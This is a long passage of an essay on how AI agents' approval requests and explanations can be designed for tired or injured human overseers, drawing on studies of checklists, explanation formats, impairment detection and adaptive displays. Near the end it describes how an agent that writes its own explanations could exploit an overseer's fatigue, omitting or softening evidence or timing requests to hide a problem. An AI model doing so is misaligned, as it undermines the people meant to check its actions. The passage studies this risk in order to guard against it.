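The best argument for brevity is that overseers learn nothing from an explanation they don't read. Impaired overseers probably have less effort to spare for reading, and an unread paragraph may still reassure them by looking thorough. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) measured how much chatbots write when a short answer would do and found that newer and more capable models are not consistently briefer, so developers can't count on better models to write less. But more capable models don't inevitably write too much either, so developers could reduce the excess.

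The argument for full detail is that the AI whose judgement is in question usually chooses what to cut. If the engineer's agent has not realised that its backup covers different customers, it has no reason to think the customer list is important. Asked for thirty words, it will probably write that it made a backup today and that the deletion is safe. A longer version might have included the list because it included everything, and a careful reader could have noticed the mismatch. Instructing the AI to keep evidence against the action would help only if the AI recognised that evidence.

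Even so, a tired engineer might well miss the mismatch in the longer version. The detail makes it possible to catch the error, but how useful that is depends on the reader.

If overseers get a short summary with the full text one click away, they must decide whether to click before knowing what the text contains, and people are not very good at this. In one experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders using an AI's predictions of who would default. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations, which could reveal that the AI was penalising women or non-White borrowers. An engineer has less reason to avoid the details of a backup. A second experiment is more worrying here, because participants undervalued explanations even when these would have made their decisions more accurate.

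The information a summary gives about uncertainty may therefore matter more than its length. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the system puts a warning on one request in five, and that those requests contain four-fifths of its mistakes. For requests with a warning, p rises from 0.05 to 0.2, so the impaired overseer from the table would expect to save 100 by opening the full text, for an effort of 30. For the rest, p falls to 0.0125 and the expected saving to about 6, so the overseer would leave the text closed.

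The overseer gains an average of 14 per request, compared with 10 if they check a shorter text every time. But they catch only 40% of the mistakes instead of 50%, because they miss every mistake that comes without a warning. Where a single missed error could be catastrophic, the shorter text for every request might be the better choice, provided it keeps the contrary evidence. If the AI is most confident when it is most badly wrong, its worst mistakes will come without warnings.

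The full text is still worth keeping for other readers. A colleague who starts work at 8 a.m. could review the explanations the engineer approved overnight without reading, and might notice the wrong list of customers in time to recover the data.

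## What form an explanation should take

Two short explanations can leave the reader with different amounts of work. For the engineer's deletion request, one might read "Delete these records now", an instruction the engineer can only follow or refuse. Another might read "The backup is complete, but it covers different customers", which describes the situation but leaves the engineer to work out what to do.

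Designers also have to decide whether to use prose, a list, a picture or speech, how to express doubt, and whether to argue for one option or several. The experiments on these choices mostly tested people who were presumably rested and uninjured, though some faced a simulated emergency. Applying their results to impaired overseers is therefore an inference.

### Describing the problem or giving an order

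Ice can form on an aircraft's wings or on its tailplane, the small wing at the back, and the two require nearly opposite responses. If iced wings stall, the pilot should push the nose down and add power. If an iced tailplane stalls, the pilot should pull back and retract the flaps. Pilots know wing ice well but seldom encounter tailplane ice.

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001), 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a *status display* that described the icing problem, and nine had a *command display* that showed which action to take.

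Accurate status and command displays both helped pilots handle icing. When a display was wrong, pilots did worse than those who had no display, and the drop in performance was especially large with command displays and unfamiliar icing. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

A likely reason is that a pilot can compare "ice on the tail" with how the aircraft is handling, but has to guess the diagnosis behind "pull back" before checking it. But wrong status displays also did harm, and with nine pilots in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain.

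It is harder to say which display suits someone who has just woken up. Let G be the extra benefit of a correct command over a correct description, and L the extra harm of a wrong command over a wrong description. If both are positive, commands do better on average only when the AI is right more often than

L / (G + L)

Compared with describing the situation, telling an overseer what to do gains G when the AI is right and loses L when it is wrong. If L is nine times G, a command is better than a description only if the AI is right more than 90% of the time. A groggy overseer may struggle to get from a description to an action, which would raise G. If G tripled, the threshold would drop to 75%. But the same overseer may also be worse at spotting a bad command, which would raise L. If L tripled as well, the threshold would go back to 90%. Nobody seems to have measured either quantity in impaired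 people.

Doctors make both kinds of judgement, since a diagnosis describes a problem and a treatment is an action. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) examines how AI explanations affect ophthalmologists' efficiency and diagnostic accuracy across both tasks. An explanation could take up doctors' time without changing their accuracy. Wabro (2024) raises this concern about time-sensitive care in *Could XAI harm patients in time-sensitive environments?*

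### Why crisis checklists work

Commands can work very well if someone has tested them beforehand. In *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists*, Arriaga, Bader and colleagues (2013) put 17 operating-room teams from three hospitals through 106 simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. Each team handled half of its emergencies with written checklists available and half from memory.

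Teams missed 6% of the life-saving steps with the checklists and 23% without them. Every team did better with the checklists, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for learning and tiredness over the session. Nearly all participants (97%) said they would want the team to use the checklist if they were the patient in such a crisis.

The trial counted steps that the checklists were designed to prompt, so it shows that teams did what the lists recommended, but not that more patients would have lived. The teams also weren't deliberately impaired.

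There are still good reasons to expect a checklist to help a stressed reader. Individual clinicians rarely face these crises, so few have practised the steps recently. A list lets them recognise the steps instead of recalling them, and recognition held up better than recall in the concussed patients in Brazil. It also puts the steps in order, so nobody has to rearrange them mentally, which stress seems to make harder. One person can read the list aloud while another works. The trial didn't test which of these features made the difference.

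An explanation that an AI writes on the spot lacks most of these advantages. The checklists' developers had pilot-tested them before the trial, and Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* advises surgical teams to rehearse with them, but nobody can rehearse with a text that doesn't exist until the emergency. Many people read a printed list, so one of them may find a mistake and have it corrected for everyone. A mistake in a generated explanation may have only one, exhausted reader. An AI's explanation may also try to persuade its reader that there is a problem, which a bleeding checklist doesn't do.

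A printed list can't cover a crisis that nobody foresaw, though, and following the list for the wrong crisis is much like obeying a command display that is wrong. One compromise is a fixed form that an organisation tests in advance and its software fills in from current records. If the number of patients is missing, a line such as "Patients affected: ___" stays blank, whereas a fluent paragraph can leave the patients out without any sign of a gap. We can only guess whether impaired overseers would notice the blank.

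### Reasons that persuade

Written reasons can make a recommendation more convincing without improving the reader's decision. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a real competition for ideas to make healthcare fairer, where 72 experts and 156 other screeners assessed 48 entries. They assessed some entries alone and others after seeing GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, with or without its reasons.

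When the AI recommended failing an entry on objective criteria (measurable facts), giving reasons did not change how often screeners followed it. On subjective criteria, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons, and experts were no more resistant than non-experts. Screeners who clicked around more were more likely to override a recommendation to fail an entry on objective criteria, particularly if they were given the reasons. This fits the idea that reasons are useful when they contain something to check, although people who already had doubts may simply have clicked more.

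Lane and colleagues' findings became less favourable to explanations between versions of their study. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) analysed 3,002 decisions and found that screeners did better with AI recommendations, whether or not these came with reasons, and that adding reasons brought no further improvement. According to Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), the 2026 version found that bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. It also found that reasons suppress "productive overrides", in which a person rightly refuses a flawed recommendation.

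Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that about 75% of decisions matched the AI's with either kind of help, compared with 54% when people worked alone. Reasons led screeners to pass fewer weak entries but reject more good ones. In signal detection terms, that looks more like a changed criterion than better sensitivity. (Four experts decided which entries were good, so a "wrong" rejection means one that this panel disagreed with.)

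The researchers connect the rejections to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news extra weight. Rejecting an entry also feels safe because it changes nothing. An overseer could similarly misjudge any action that looks cautious, such as shutting down a system that patients depend on.

### Pictures and speech

A visual explanation may persuade less than a written one. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays with help from an AI. Its advice came with a written explanation, a heat map of the areas that influenced it, both, or neither. The written explanations led to overreliance, and adding a heat map reduced it.

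A visual explanation still has to make the AI's answer easier to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading task in which examining the AI's explanation was as hard as doing the task, so people accepted the answer without checking it. A heat map that covers a whole lung might not help either, because the overseer would still have to search the whole lung.

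The reader's expertise also matters. An experiment on skin disease compared four formats: a confidence figure alone, similar images, heat maps and plain-language explanations (HospiMedica, *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*). *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports that non-experts deferred to the AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. An exhausted doctor still has medical training, so we shouldn't assume that fatigue makes doctors respond like non-experts. But nobody seems to have tested whether clinicians keep this advantage after a night without sleep.

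There is less evidence on speech. Spoken words can't be reread, which is a problem for a listener with poor recall. My guess is that reading aloud from a screen that stays visible, as a surgical team can do with a checklist, would avoid this.

### The first line and the expression of doubt

The risk of opening with the recommendation is that an impaired reader will stop there, much as stressed students chose an answer before seeing every option. An early version of the skin disease research, with 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors, found that when the AI's suggestion was wrong, showing it first led both groups to worse results.

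Putting all the evidence first isn't safe either, because a tired reader may not reach the part that matters. The fact most likely to change the decision should probably come first, whichever side it supports. For the engineer, that is the mismatch in the backup, if the system has detected it.

A bare number may convey doubt better than a fluent paragraph. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments in which Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues compared four kinds of support. People caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when it explained itself in prose, and 37.5% when they saw only its estimate of how likely it was to be right. But the difference among the four kinds was not quite statistically significant (p = .055), and the paper's revised abstract concludes that "no single support strategy is universally effective".

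Words can also convey a model's confidence, as Steyvers and colleagues found when they matched phrases such as "I am not sure" to the model's internal probability. But readers may interpret a word like "likely" differently, and they can also misjudge a bare percentage. Writing "in 100 cases like this, about 30 are false alarms" at least makes the false alarms explicit. We can only guess whether that helps impaired overseers, and no format can correct an estimate that is badly wrong.

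### Arguing both sides

The AI could give the case against its recommendation as well as the case for it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) found that arguments for and against an AI's answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while one-sided explanations did not. *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza) proposes a similar system for medicine, modelled on the courtroom, that would show doctors what to consider instead of recommending what to do.

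Two-sided explanations should most help an overseer who would otherwise never think of the alternative. But the reader has to hold two arguments in mind and compare them, and stress and concussion seem to make that kind of work harder. And if an agent's requests are right 95% of the time, a well-written objection to every one could lead a tired overseer to stop a lot of good work.

Replacing the second argument with one fact that would change the answer, and a way to check it, may work better for an impaired reader, though this format is also a guess. For example, "This is a mistake if customer 4,012 is missing from the backup" gives the engineer something to look up.

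### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Some designs make people think by withholding the AI's answer at first. Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard tested three of these *cognitive forcing functions* in 2021. People had to make their own decision first, wait for the AI's answer, or ask to see it. Together, the three designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

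Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that people already inclined to reason things through benefited most. An experiment at Beijing Normal University with 1,000 students using ChatGPT found a similar effect. The article also warns that people tend to abandon consumer tools that demand effort, even when the effort improves their decisions. An overseer usually can't abandon the tool, but can avoid the effort by typing any answer to make the AI's appear.

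It is unclear whether forced effort would help an exhausted overseer. Exhaustion is temporary, so it may not have the same effect as a person's lasting inclination to think hard. The sleepless students in Berlin checked thoroughly without being forced to, probably because they regarded checking as part of their main task.

There is another risk if the overseer's first answer is poor, because people who disagree with an AI tend to keep their own answer. Imagine 100 requests to approve, of which 10 are wrong. A rested overseer would judge 80% of them correctly unaided and an impaired one 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If both decide first and then switch to the AI's answer at the rates Berger and colleagues found (34% when it is right, 20% when it is wrong), the results are:

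| Overseer | Wrong requests stopped, of 10 | Right requests stopped, of 90 | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, decides first | about 6 | about 12 | 84.5% |
| Impaired, decides first | about 5 | about 24 | 71% |
| Approves everything unread | 0 | 0 | 90% |

On these invented numbers, deciding first lets even the impaired overseer catch about half of the errors, which is far better than approving everything, but it also stops twice as many good requests. That may be acceptable for a deletion, which can wait until morning, but not for a request where delay is dangerous. The result also depends on impaired people being as reluctant to change their minds as everyone else. Sleep-deprived students took more of an adviser's advice when they had no way to check it, so real results could differ in either direction.

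Agreement between the overseer and the AI can also mislead. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) describes research on when AI advice makes people more or less accurate. One danger is advice that repeats what the person already knows. An engineer who has formed a view from an alert might mistake the AI's agreement for an independent second opinion when it is based on the same alert.

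### A request to isolate part of a hospital's network

An AI agent protects a hospital's computer network. At 4 a.m. it asks the on-call engineer for permission to cut the intensive care segment off from the rest of the network. A workstation there has started trying to log in to 40 other machines. This could be malicious software spreading, or a security scan that nobody entered in the calendar. The agent estimates a 70% chance of an attack, and we assume here that its estimates are accurate on average.

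If the agent can write freely, it might produce "Malicious lateral movement detected. Immediate isolation recommended to protect patient safety. Confidence: high." This message combines a command with a one-sided reason and a vague word about certainty. It also omits that isolation would stop 22 bedside monitors from sending alarms to the nurses' desk.

That omission could decide the matter. Let p be the chance of an attack, A the harm that isolation would prevent if the attack is real, and B the harm it would do if it isn't. Isolating is worthwhile on average if

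p > B / (A + B)

If nurses can watch every bed, A might be four times B, and isolation makes sense at any probability above 20%. If they can't, a patient could deteriorate unnoticed. If that risk makes B ten times larger, the threshold rises to 71%, just above the agent's estimate. Calling intensive care to check whether nurses can watch every bed could therefore help the decision more than further argument about whether the attack is real.

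The agent may have no data on how many nurses are on the ward. Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance*, describe a similar gap in eye care, where specialised AI is good at deciding on referrals but relies on assumptions that may not hold in practice. They propose using explanations to help clinicians compare the AI's predictions with their own experience.

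A rested engineer could receive this:

> It is 04:00. At 03:52, a workstation on the intensive care network began trying to log in to 40 other machines. This may be an attack, because no scan is in the calendar and the workstation is using the password of a nurse who is off duty. It may also be a harmless scan, because no files have changed and an unlisted scan in October looked the same. Cutting off the network would stop an attack from spreading to other wards, but it would also stop 22 bedside monitors from sending alarms to the nurses' desk. Reconnecting takes five minutes. You can cut off the network, leave it connected, or find out more. After you choose, you will see the AI's recommendation and its estimate.

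An engineer whom the request has just woken could receive a shorter version that prescribes the checks but not the verdict:

> The intensive care network may be under attack. Cutting it off would stop 22 bedside monitors from sending alarms to the nurses' desk.
>
> 1. Call the nurse in charge on 4410 and ask whether staff can watch all 22 beds.
> 2. Call the security desk on 4425 and ask whether anyone is running a scan.
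> 3. Choose whether to cut the network off or leave it connected.
>
> In 100 cases like this, about 70 are attacks and 30 are false alarms.

The engineer will still have sleep inertia when the calls end, and an attack may spread in the meantime. But the calls bring in two people who are already awake and know things the agent doesn't.

The third engineer slipped on the stairs an hour ago and has a mild concussion:

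For example, the screen could open with a warning that intensive care's network may be under attack, and that cutting it off would stop 22 bedside monitors from sending alarms to the nurses' desk. Next could come an instruction to call the second engineer on 4431, who will decide, and read the screen aloud. Below that could be two questions, each with a contact and a space for the answer. The first is whether staff can watch all 22 beds (nurse in charge, 4410), and the second is whether anyone is running a scan (security desk, 4425). The last line could state that in 100 cases like this, about 70 are attacks and 30 are false alarms.

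The answers stay on the screen, so the injured engineer doesn't have to remember the first call while making the second. Some of the choices in these messages have much better support than others:

| Choice | Message | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the problem instead of ordering an action | All three | Sarter and Schroeder, on pilots who were presumably rested |
| Give signs on both sides | Rested | Palod and colleagues, on ordinary readers |
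| Ask for a decision before showing the AI's | Rested | The Harvard experiment; leaving this out of the other two messages is a guess |
| Put the harm to patients in the opening lines | Just woken, concussed | Inferred from experiments on sleep loss and stress |
| Number the steps | Just woken | Arriaga and colleagues, on teams that were already awake |
| Show the chance of an attack as a count | Just woken, concussed | A guess; the experiment by Cohen and colleagues used a probability, and its result was inconclusive |
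| Leave out the AI's recommendation | Just woken, concussed | A guess |
| Keep the answers on the screen | Concussed | Inferred from the Brazilian patients' poor recall |
| Have a second engineer decide | Concussed | A guess |

The hospital could test the guesses fairly easily because most of the wording is fixed. It could wake volunteer engineers at 4 a.m. and send them the second message, sometimes about an attack and sometimes about a scan, then count how often they cut off the network in each case. Staff would also get to know the form before they needed it.

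## Detecting impairment and adapting the explanation

The hospital's three messages suit three different engineers, so the system has to detect which one is reading. It could question the engineer, give them a short test, take readings from their body, track how they handle requests, or use information about what is happening around them. Researchers have mostly used these methods to measure alertness or workload, and none directly measures whether someone can judge an explanation.

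| Method | Accuracy so far | Burden | A typical false alarm | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | Poor after weeks of short nights | Seconds | A nurse feels slow but is reacting normally | Low, unless managers see the answers |
| Short reaction test | Good for lapses of attention, though experts dispute the shortest version | 3 to 10 minutes | A phone rings during the test | Moderate |
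| Body sensors | Over 90% for workload in laboratories, much lower in one live test | Wearing and calibrating equipment | An engineer's heart is racing from the stairs | High, because the readings reveal health |
| Behaviour during review | Weak | None | An expert approves quickly because the case is easy | High, because it tracks all their work |
| Surroundings | Untested | None | A veteran stays calm in a noisy emergency | Low |

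People who have slept badly for weeks often don't notice how far they have declined, so an overseer's "I'm fine" is weak evidence of their condition. A specific fact, such as "I've just woken up", is much more useful. The system would have to ask for it, because people seldom volunteer that they are struggling. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which often fewer than 10% of people answering a survey used the optional help.

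The usual reaction test is the psychomotor vigilance test, in which a person presses a button as soon as a signal appears, but not before. In *Use of the psychomotor vigilance test*, Mollicone, Kan and colleagues (2023) had air ambulance crews give themselves a three-minute version on duty, and counted 12 lapses and false starts as a fail. In one comparison described in *Occupation-Induced Fatigue and Impacts on Emergency First Responders*, the vigilance test detected fatigue better than three other tests, including one that required people to hold back a response.

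It is less clear that a three-minute test is enough. *Decreased psychomotor vigilance of female shift workers after working night shifts* (2019) describes the short version's accuracy as acceptable. But Antler, Yamazaki and colleagues (2022), in *The 3-Minute Psychomotor Vigilance Test Demonstrates Inadequate Convergent Validity*, followed 83 adults through sleep loss and recovery and found that the short version did not agree well enough with the ten-minute one. Using the ten-minute version could delay the response to a possible attack on the hospital's network.

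Even the long version of the test could pass people who are still impaired, since a short sleep can restore reaction times without restoring the ability to hold back a response. An engineer in that state might pass and still approve the forty-first deletion.

Body sensors don't interrupt anyone once they are working. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite laboratory accuracy above 90% for estimating workload from eye trackers and sensors worn on the body. But at about 90% accuracy, half of a sensor's alarms could still be false. If 10 of 100 on-call engineers are impaired, and the sensor correctly classifies 90% of both the impaired and the fit, it would flag nine impaired engineers and nine fit ones.

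The equipment can also be inconvenient. In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) recorded brain activity through nine wet electrodes on each person's scalp, after two calibration exercises. Even with a reading, it isn't obvious how software should respond. Paderborn University's *Between excitement and composure* reports an experiment on 73 people in which those with high or low emotional arousal followed AI recommendations more often than those in between, so a slow pulse doesn't guarantee that someone is reading critically.

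Behaviour during review is easier to record. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for approvals that get faster while the approval rate stays the same, review times that don't increase for more complex work, and overseers who stop asking for evidence when the stakes rise. But an alarm for hasty approvals would have missed the sleep-deprived students in Berlin, who slowed down and checked more.

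In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) had little success with a related problem, inferring how much people trusted an AI from the record of their interactions with it. None of their five methods scored above about 0.5 at detecting high or low trust, on a scale where 1 means finding every case with no false alarms.

Monitoring also changes the behavior it measures. An engineer who knows that fast approvals count against them can leave a request open without reviewing it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. *Physiological and Behavioral Modeling of Stress and Cognitive Load* (2026) recommends telling people which signals the software monitors and letting them opt in, though an employee may find it hard to refuse.

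### Planted errors

A more direct check is to plant an error in the AI's output and see whether the overseer catches it, as Anthropic did with the dangerous command it slipped into its testers' coding sessions. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors canaries, and suggest that a miss could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

Planted errors test whether overseers can catch mistakes, which is the ability that matters, but a missed error doesn't show why the overseer missed it. Few of Anthropic's testers refused the command, for example, though most were presumably rested.

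A single miss is also weak evidence of impairment. Suppose that fit overseers catch 80% of planted errors, impaired ones catch 50%, and one overseer in ten is impaired. One miss raises the chance of impairment from 10% to about 22%. Three misses in a row raise it to about 63%, if the misses are independent, but by then the overseer has spent time on three fake cases.

AESIA would allow planted errors only in test environments, because in live use they could cause a real mistake. In its example, the insulin pump proposes a wrong dose, and the doctor has to mark it as wrong and enter the right one. Live software could block the planted action even if the overseer approves it, but other problems would remain. A fake request to isolate intensive care at 4 a.m. would take up the time of both the engineer and the nurse in charge. An engineer who knows about the tests might also mistake a real attack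 for a test.

It therefore seems sensible to plant errors in drills, including drills at 4 a.m., but not during emergencies. The drawback is that there is then no fresh measure of how well the review works in an emergency, when it matters most.

### Estimating a submarine crew's workload

Conklin and colleagues propose to estimate workload from the surroundings. On the submarine they imagine, the sailor who runs the combat system also monitors a cybersecurity display covering nearly a thousand devices. An AI raises alerts and gives its reasoning for each, faster than anyone can read. Some alerts concern faults that the crew can't fix at sea, so sailors learn to ignore the display. The design works in six steps:

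1. **Estimate the workload.** Simple rules turn data that the submarine already records into a low, medium or high workload. A torpedo in the water, more than 15 tracked contacts, or three manoeuvres in an hour each count as high. Running deep counts as low.
2. **Estimate the sailor's capacity.** The higher the workload, the less review the system assumes the sailor can do.
3. **Estimate cyber exposure separately.** Active communications make a real intrusion more likely, so they lower the bar for raising an alert. They don't change the workload estimate.
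4. **Score each alert's risk.** The score draws on the AI's confidence, signs of whether its stated reasoning is faithful, and the length of that reasoning, which also helps predict how long a review will take.
5. **Check whether help is available.** The crew can reach experts ashore only if it has a working link and permission to transmit.
6. **Choose an action.** A program called the allocator spends the sailor's capacity on the most valuable reviews first.

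The allocator has four actions to choose from:

| Action | What happens |
|---|---|
| Handle automatically | The AI deals with the alert and logs it |
| Spot check | The sailor sees the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning |
| Full audit | The sailor reviews all of the reasoning |
| Escalate | A cyber team ashore takes the case, if the crew can reach it |

When the submarine is at periscope depth, with its communications on and 20 contacts around it, workload and exposure are both high. The AI would then log a notice about old printer software without showing it to anyone. If a device seemed to be taking orders from an attacker, the allocator could show the sailor one step of the reasoning or send the case ashore.

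Conklin and colleagues report no test results for this proposal, and they say the rules still need calibrating. Their central claim is that data on the surroundings can predict worse human review, which they call "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result".

Even if the claim is right, the design would detect when a crew is busy but not when it is impaired. The allocator would treat a sailor who has been awake for 24 hours on a quiet, deep transit as having plenty of capacity, and would send them more to review. Adding hours awake to the estimate might help, though the design would then need data about the person as well as the room.

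The design also assumes that the conditions that raise workload are the ones that cut the crew off from help. Its own rules don't always fit this assumption, since they count running deep as low workload even though the crew can't call ashore then. The design leaves out some signals that an attacker could influence, but it still uses the volume of alerts to estimate capacity. An attacker who could flood the display with alerts might make the sailor look too busy to see the one that mattered.

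### Experiments on systems that adapt

Several experiments have tested systems that respond to a person's workload, difficulty or trust. None set out to test people who were short of sleep or injured, so applying the results to impaired overseers is an inference.

Liu and colleagues had 32 people answer general-knowledge questions while sensors recorded their skin conductance and mouse movements. When the readings suggested that someone was struggling, a language model offered an explanation. People got 62% of questions right when the offers followed their estimated need, 55% when the timing was random and 51% when the system adjusted in the wrong direction. Timing may not fully account for the higher score, because people also accepted more explanations when they were well timed, about 10 per 20 questions instead of 6 or 7.

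The detector matched people's reports of needing help only 61% of the time. It missed about a fifth of the cases where they wanted help. Since it offered help about 14 times per 20 questions, it must also have offered it on roughly 60% of the questions where they didn't want it. Those false alarms did little harm because people could decline. They would be more serious in a system that removed information whenever it classified the reader as struggling.

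Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, tested a system that could show less. Online participants searched simulated buildings for gunmen, with advice from a robot that was right 70% of the time. The system estimated their trust from whether they followed the advice and their workload from how long they took, then varied the detail it gave. It chose the detail to maximise

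R = ζR_T + (1 − ζ)R_W

where R_T rewards good decisions, R_W rewards quick ones, and the designers set ζ, the weight on good decisions.

Always showing the most detail produced the best decisions and the slowest responses. The adaptive versions fell between the most and least detailed fixed displays on both measures. With ζ at 0.5, the system never showed the most detailed version. The designers had chosen ζ beforehand, so the detail a busy participant could see depended on their choice.

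Less detail didn't always reduce workload, either. In the researchers' model, people who were already overloaded were more likely to recover with medium detail than with low detail. Akash and colleagues suggest that too little information may have confused them.

In Aricò and colleagues' experiment, 12 trainee air traffic controllers used a radar display that adapted to their brain activity. When that activity suggested a high workload, the display showed only critical alarms and hid aircraft that were irrelevant to their sector. Senior controllers and design specialists had helped decide what to hide in sessions before the experiment. The trainees' workload dropped, but this doesn't by itself show that they missed fewer dangers.

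An adaptive system can also add information. Srinivasan and Thomason asked people to rate their trust in an AI after each question. When trust was high, the system gave reasons why its answer might be wrong, and when trust was low, it gave reasons in favour. They tested this with a language model on science questions. At moments of high or low trust, accuracy rose from 58.4% to 67.8%. People with high trust who had first disagreed with a wrong AI answer switched to it 42.4% of the time, down from 56.4%. This approach doesn't withhold information, but it gives people more to read, which might not suit an exhausted overseer.

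Other results are harder to apply to oversight. In *From Gaze to Guidance* (Maes and Amores, 2026), people remembered more of what they had read when an AI assistant could see where they had been looking. *SAHRTA* (2020) describes a system for human-robot teams that lowered most measures of workload in overloaded participants, partly by taking over tasks.

Users' ratings are a poor way to judge systems that adapt to the user's state. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people who believed that a system was adapting to their stress rated it as more responsive to stress than people who expected no adaptation (19.1 against 15.1), even though the system did not adapt. They did not report a lower workload.

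### What the weakened overseer does not see

When a system shortens its explanation for an impaired overseer, it also determines what that overseer will not see. Suppose software infers that the engineer approving deletions is tired and cuts the next explanation to two lines. This removes the list of customers that would have shown that the backup was the wrong one, and a tired engineer is less likely to notice that anything is missing.

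A shortened explanation is riskier if the agent asking for permission also writes it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what an overseer won't inspect could choose explanations, or moments to ask, that hide a problem. Measuring the overseer's fatigue would make that prediction easier.

The case for adapting anyway is that any fixed explanation will be either too long for an impaired reader or not detailed enough for a rested one. Whether adaptation does better depends on how well the detector works and on what the short version leaves out.

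In this invented example, 30 of 100 wrong requests reach impaired overseers, who don't read the full text. Rested overseers catch 80% of errors with the full text. With a short text that keeps the evidence against the action, rested overseers catch 60% and impaired ones 50%. With a short text that omits that evidence, rested overseers catch 30% and impaired ones 20%. The last row uses the approximate error rates of Liu and colleagues' detector.

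| Design | Errors caught if the short text keeps the contrary evidence | Errors caught if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Full text for everyone | 56 | 56 |
| Short text for everyone | 57 | 27 |
| Adaptive, perfect detector | 71 | 62 |
| Adaptive, detector like Liu and colleagues' | about 59 | about 40 |

Adapting the explanation is clearly worthwhile with a perfect detector but gains almost nothing with a mediocre one. If the short explanation is one-sided, adapting with a mediocre detector does real harm, mainly because rested overseers who are misclassified as impaired don't see the evidence.

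Fixed forms avoid that risk, because a faulty sensor can't change what is on the screen. Staff can also practise with them, as they can with crisis checklists. A display that keeps changing may be a burden. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that their model did not account for the effect of rapid changes in detail. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (2025) adds that tailoring the level of detail has helped novices under load but may frustrate experts.

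For now, it is probably better for an organisation to write and test a small set of fixed forms in advance, and to use detection only to choose between them. Each form would state the possible harm and the strongest evidence against the action, and every reader could open the full version. With the hospital's three messages, the system could ask the engineer a question such as "Have you just woken up, or hurt yourself?" and use the fuller message if the answer is no. Some impaired engineers would answer no, but they would still see all the evidence.

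### Checking what the system left out

The most important safeguard is having someone other than the agent set the rules, because this stops the agent from choosing how much of its own case to reveal. In the radar experiment, people who knew the job decided what the display could hide. But the agent can still have some influence under rules set by others. If a rule allows a short explanation for routine deletions and the agent decides which deletions are routine, it still controls what the engineer sees.

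A log lets people find such cases later. Conklin and colleagues would keep every alert the AI handled without showing the sailor, so that someone could inspect the decision to hide it. A useful log of explanations would hold the full version, the version on the screen, and the reading that triggered the change. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's summaries with the raw record of its actions, since a full explanation can be wrong too.

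Someone who is rested then has to read the log. Suppose it contains 1,000 shortened explanations, five of which omit something serious. An auditor who reads 100 at random has about a 41% chance of finding at least one of the five. Focusing on irreversible actions would improve the odds if most of the serious omissions involved them, but the auditor still needs to check some explanations at random because the system's own risk scores may be wrong. An audit the next morning can't help a patient whose monitor was cut off overnight, though it might lead the hospital to change the form.

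Conklin and colleagues also want the system to have the sailor review some cases it would otherwise handle alone. This would keep the sailor in practice and make it harder to assume the automation is always right. They treat it as a requirement because a system that handles more alerts during busy periods could train people to approve whatever is left. But in a crisis, every forced review uses some of the attention that the design is meant to save.

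The last safeguard, which Mitchell and colleagues propose, is to check whether the agent's output becomes more confident, easier to skim, or longer and denser as the reader shows more signs of fatigue. Such a shift could mean that the agent is adapting to weak oversight or encouraging it, perhaps because its developers trained it on tired people's approvals. Mitchell and colleagues present the check as a new idea and report no test of it.

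Comparing the agent's responses to the same request, once with signs of a tired reader and once without, would be more reliable than comparing day with night, because the requests at 4 a.m. may be different. If the rules allow a shorter text for tired readers, a drop in length is fine. But if "I could not confirm which customers the backup covers" becomes "the backup is complete", the agent has changed its claim, and the organisation should stop it from writing the short version.

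## What to change besides the explanation

Even an honest explanation can't restore the reader's capacity to decide, though it can make a decision less demanding by supplying the right record, doing the arithmetic or keeping the evidence on the screen. If an explanation makes a decision so easy that even an exhausted engineer can't get it wrong, the AI has made the decision and the engineer is only approving it.

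Mitchell and colleagues think better explanations and logs are necessary but not enough, because they rely on the mental capacities that long use of AI weakens. Breaks, rotations and audits don't depend on the overseer's judgement at the moment of approval, so they can still work when that judgement is poor. Mitchell and colleagues propose these measures but haven't tested them. Most of the evidence from other fields comes from studies that didn't select participants for being impaired, so applying it to impaired overseers is usually an inference.

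### Acting now or pausing

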